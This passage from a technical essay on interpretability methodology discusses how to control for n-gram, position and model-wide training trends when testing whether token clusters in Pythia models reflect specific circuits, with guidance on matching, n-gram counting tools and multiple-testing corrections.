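Collecting more text won't supply the other missing matches. If a property follows from the bigram itself, every occurrence of the bigram has that property. Researchers would then need edited text, but the model might respond to how strange the edited text is.

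### Controlling for too much

A stricter match isn't always better. Matching tokens on the model's own loss would help account for surprising tokens tending to have longer vectors, but it could also remove part of the effect being measured, because the loss is partly a result of the mechanism under test.

Suppose the loss is usually about 6 when an uncommon token pair first appears and about 2 when it appears again, because an induction head helps predict the repeat. Matching on loss would then compare repeats where the head failed with first occurrences that were easy to predict for another reason. The comparison could show no difference even if the induction head caused the whole group.

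Instead of matching tokens on loss, researchers could match them on how surprising they are based on n-gram counts, which do not depend on the model. They could also compare the directions of the vectors after adjusting for their strength. If the difference appears only when tokens are not matched on loss, either response strength or the mechanism could explain it, and comparing directions can help separate the two.

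Matching on long n-grams causes a different problem, because almost every context becomes unique as n grows. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) took each token in text from the Pile's validation set and found the longest run of tokens just before it that also occurred in 360 billion tokens of training text. The length of this run plus one had a median of 7 and a mean of 9.1. So for about half of the tokens, the seven tokens before them never occurred in that order in the training text. In a sample of 780,000 tokens, matches would run out at much shorter lengths.

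Kim and colleagues prove that any valid test of this kind has little power when observations rarely share the same value of the confound. They address this for smooth confounds by treating nearby values as matches, which makes sense for position. N-grams have no such natural distance, because changing one token can completely change a phrase's meaning.

Matching on a long run of preceding tokens can also hold fixed the context whose effect is being tested. In a short HTML element, for example, the eight tokens before the closing tag's name may include the opening tag. Contexts that match on all eight would then have the same opening tag, so comparing them could not test whether the model uses it.

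One can match controls on the preceding token, then on the preceding two, three and four tokens, and report the difference and the number of matches each time. If the difference shrinks, the longer n-gram may explain it, or the tokens that still have matches may be unrepresentative. Recalculating the earlier differences on only those tokens would distinguish these explanations.

### Predicting membership from n-grams

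Researchers can also measure how well n-grams predict which tokens belong to a cluster. They would train a classifier on some documents and test it on others, using only features such as the token, the tokens just before it, n-gram probabilities, position and source. Rare contexts are less of a problem than with exact matching, because the classifier can learn from partial similarities, such as a preceding digit.

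Raw accuracy is useless here because an average cluster contains 0.13% of the tokens, so a classifier that labeled every token a non-member would be right 99.9% of the time. It is better to have the classifier pick as many tokens from the test documents as the cluster has members there, and count how many of those picks are members.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the classifier picks correctly 35% of the time when it knows only the token, 70% when it also knows the preceding token, and 84% when it has all the n-gram features, position and source. The remaining 16% may come from noise in cluster membership rather than from anything richer than these features. If researchers repeated the measurement and clustering with fresh chains, and the new cluster shared 88% of its members with the old one, the classifier's 84% would already be close to the limit that this noise places on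 accuracy.

The researchers could then add the property they suspect matters, such as whether a quotation is open. If the share of correct picks rose on new documents, the property would carry information that the existing features lack. If it didn't rise, the n-gram features would be enough to describe the group, but the model might still use the suspected property. For example, the preceding token might predict function calls so well that the two explanations almost always lead to the same picks.

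The n-gram features can follow the template of Michaelov and colleagues, who counted n-grams in the Pile and estimated each word's probability from the four words before it. If the full sequence never occurs, they drop the earliest word and multiply the resulting estimate by 0.4, repeating this until they find a sequence that occurs. For example, if the sequences of five and four words never occur, but the word follows the last two words in 3 of 60 cases, the estimate is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.008. Their regressions fitted 39,474 held-out words almost as well as the original words, but they predicted the model's log-probability for a word, not cluster membership.

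The test documents must also differ enough from the training documents. Liu and colleagues removed training documents that overlapped heavily with their evaluation text, because a predictor could otherwise copy the answer from them. For the Pile's repetitive mathematics problems, holding out whole types of problem would be a harder test than holding out individual documents.

### Counting n-grams in the Pile

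Bigram counts are easy to estimate from a corpus as large as the Pile. Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation lists a Pile index of 383 billion tokens, in which a pair that makes up one in a million tokens would occur about 380,000 times. Counts of longer sequences are harder to estimate. If a sequence occurs only three times, random variation in its count is more than half the count.

The bigger difficulty is that the infini-gram index uses the Llama-2 tokenizer, while Pythia has its own. Searches match only whole Llama-2 tokens, so they can't count Pythia's token pairs exactly. The mismatch matters most for the token groups made up of spaces and punctuation, because Pythia's tokenizer combines these characters differently.

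*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexes the Pile as raw bytes, so it can count any string regardless of tokenizer. But a search for "to the" would also count "to them" and "into the". EleutherAI's *tokengrams 0.3.0* is a better fit because it counts n-grams of any length in tokenised text, and its documentation uses Pythia's tokenizer in the examples. Researchers would have to build the index from the tokenised Pile themselves.

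Infini-gram can also return the distribution of next tokens after a phrase, but for phrases that occur more than 1,000 times it estimates this from 1,000 of those occurrences. A continuation with a probability of 0.1% would appear about once on average in that sample, and often not at all. For rare continuations, dividing the count of the phrase with its continuation by the count of the phrase alone gives a more reliable estimate.

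### Testing 510 groups

If researchers tested all 510 clusters at the usual 5% level, about 25 would seem to depend on something beyond the confounds even if none did. The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests, so each p-value would have to be below about 0.0001.

The smallest p-value that $M$ random shuffles can give is $1/(1+M)$, so each cluster would need at least 10,199 shuffles. It would also need enough matches. The example with three strata could never give a p-value below 1/216, however strong the effect. Six such strata would be enough, as would 14 matched pairs with one token of each kind.

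The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive. For a survey of many clusters, it may be more useful to limit the expected share of false positives among the clusters that pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the standard method for this. It sorts the p-values and finds the largest rank $k$ at which the $k$th smallest is no more than $0.05k/510$. All clusters up to that rank pass. If 100 clusters pass, the largest p-value among them can be as high as 0.0098.

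The size of each difference matters as much as its p-value, because with hundreds of matches even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Suppose a group is 2 units from other uses of the same token before matching and 0.3 units from its matched controls. Matching has removed 85% of the separation, so the group is mostly an n-gram or position effect, even if the remaining 0.3 has a very small p-value. A high p-value does not show that n-grams explain a group, since there may have been too few matches to detect a difference. A confidence interval would show whether the difference is close to zero or too imprecisely measured to tell.

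### Trends that the whole model shares

Claims about timing need another kind of control. If a group separates while a circuit is forming, the two events may be connected, but much else in the model is changing too. Ji and colleagues measured how much these other changes can matter in Pythia-1B, using all 154 of its published checkpoints.

Researchers estimated the Fisher trace, a measure of loss geometry, for each of the model's 144 attention heads and MLP layers. The Fisher trace measures how much the model's predictions change when a component's weights are shifted by small random amounts. The researchers also measured each component's causal effect by setting its output to zero and recording how much the predictions changed. They then tested whether the two quantities changed together from one checkpoint to the next, after controlling for the model's loss, the scale of its weights and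 the training step.

Most of the association between each component's geometry and its function comes from a trend that the whole model shares. The median partial rank correlation was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of components. But the correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced each component's causal effect with the median across all components, and it was 0.26 when they used the causal effect of a randomly chosen other component.

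The comparison with the median is more demanding. A single component's measurements contain a lot of individual variation, which weakens their correlation with anything else. Taking the median removes most of that variation and leaves the shared trend. Comparing 0.51 only with 0.26 would overestimate how much of the link is specific to each component.

For 82% of components, a component's geometry tracked its own causal effect better than these substitutes, so some of the link is specific. A related measure, the effect of slightly scaling a component's output up or down, did much better. Its changes correlated at 0.97 with the component's own causal effect and at 0.12 with the median. But close agreement is expected, because scaling an output slightly and setting it to zero are versions of the same intervention.

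Neither controlling for the training step nor using changes between checkpoints removed the shared trend. Both methods correct for steady upward or downward drift. They do not help if the whole model changes quickly at one point in training and slowly at another, because every component's changes will then be large and small at the same times.

The same could happen with token groups. Suppose the separation of the induction tokens grows by 1, 5 and 2 units over three intervals, and the causal effect of the induction heads grows in the same proportions. If the groups of spaces and word endings also grew by 1, 5 and 2, the match would not be specific to the induction tokens. A fair test would measure each group's distance from its matched controls at every checkpoint. It would then check whether changes in that distance follow the group's supposed circuit more closely than they follow the median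 circuit, and more closely than other groups' distances follow the same circuit.

Ji and colleagues also chose their settings using six checkpoints and calculated the statistics on the other 148. They estimated uncertainty by resampling blocks of 16 checkpoints, because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other. A study of token groups over training would need both precautions. The correlations they found may not carry over to susceptibilities, because they used a different measure of loss geometry.
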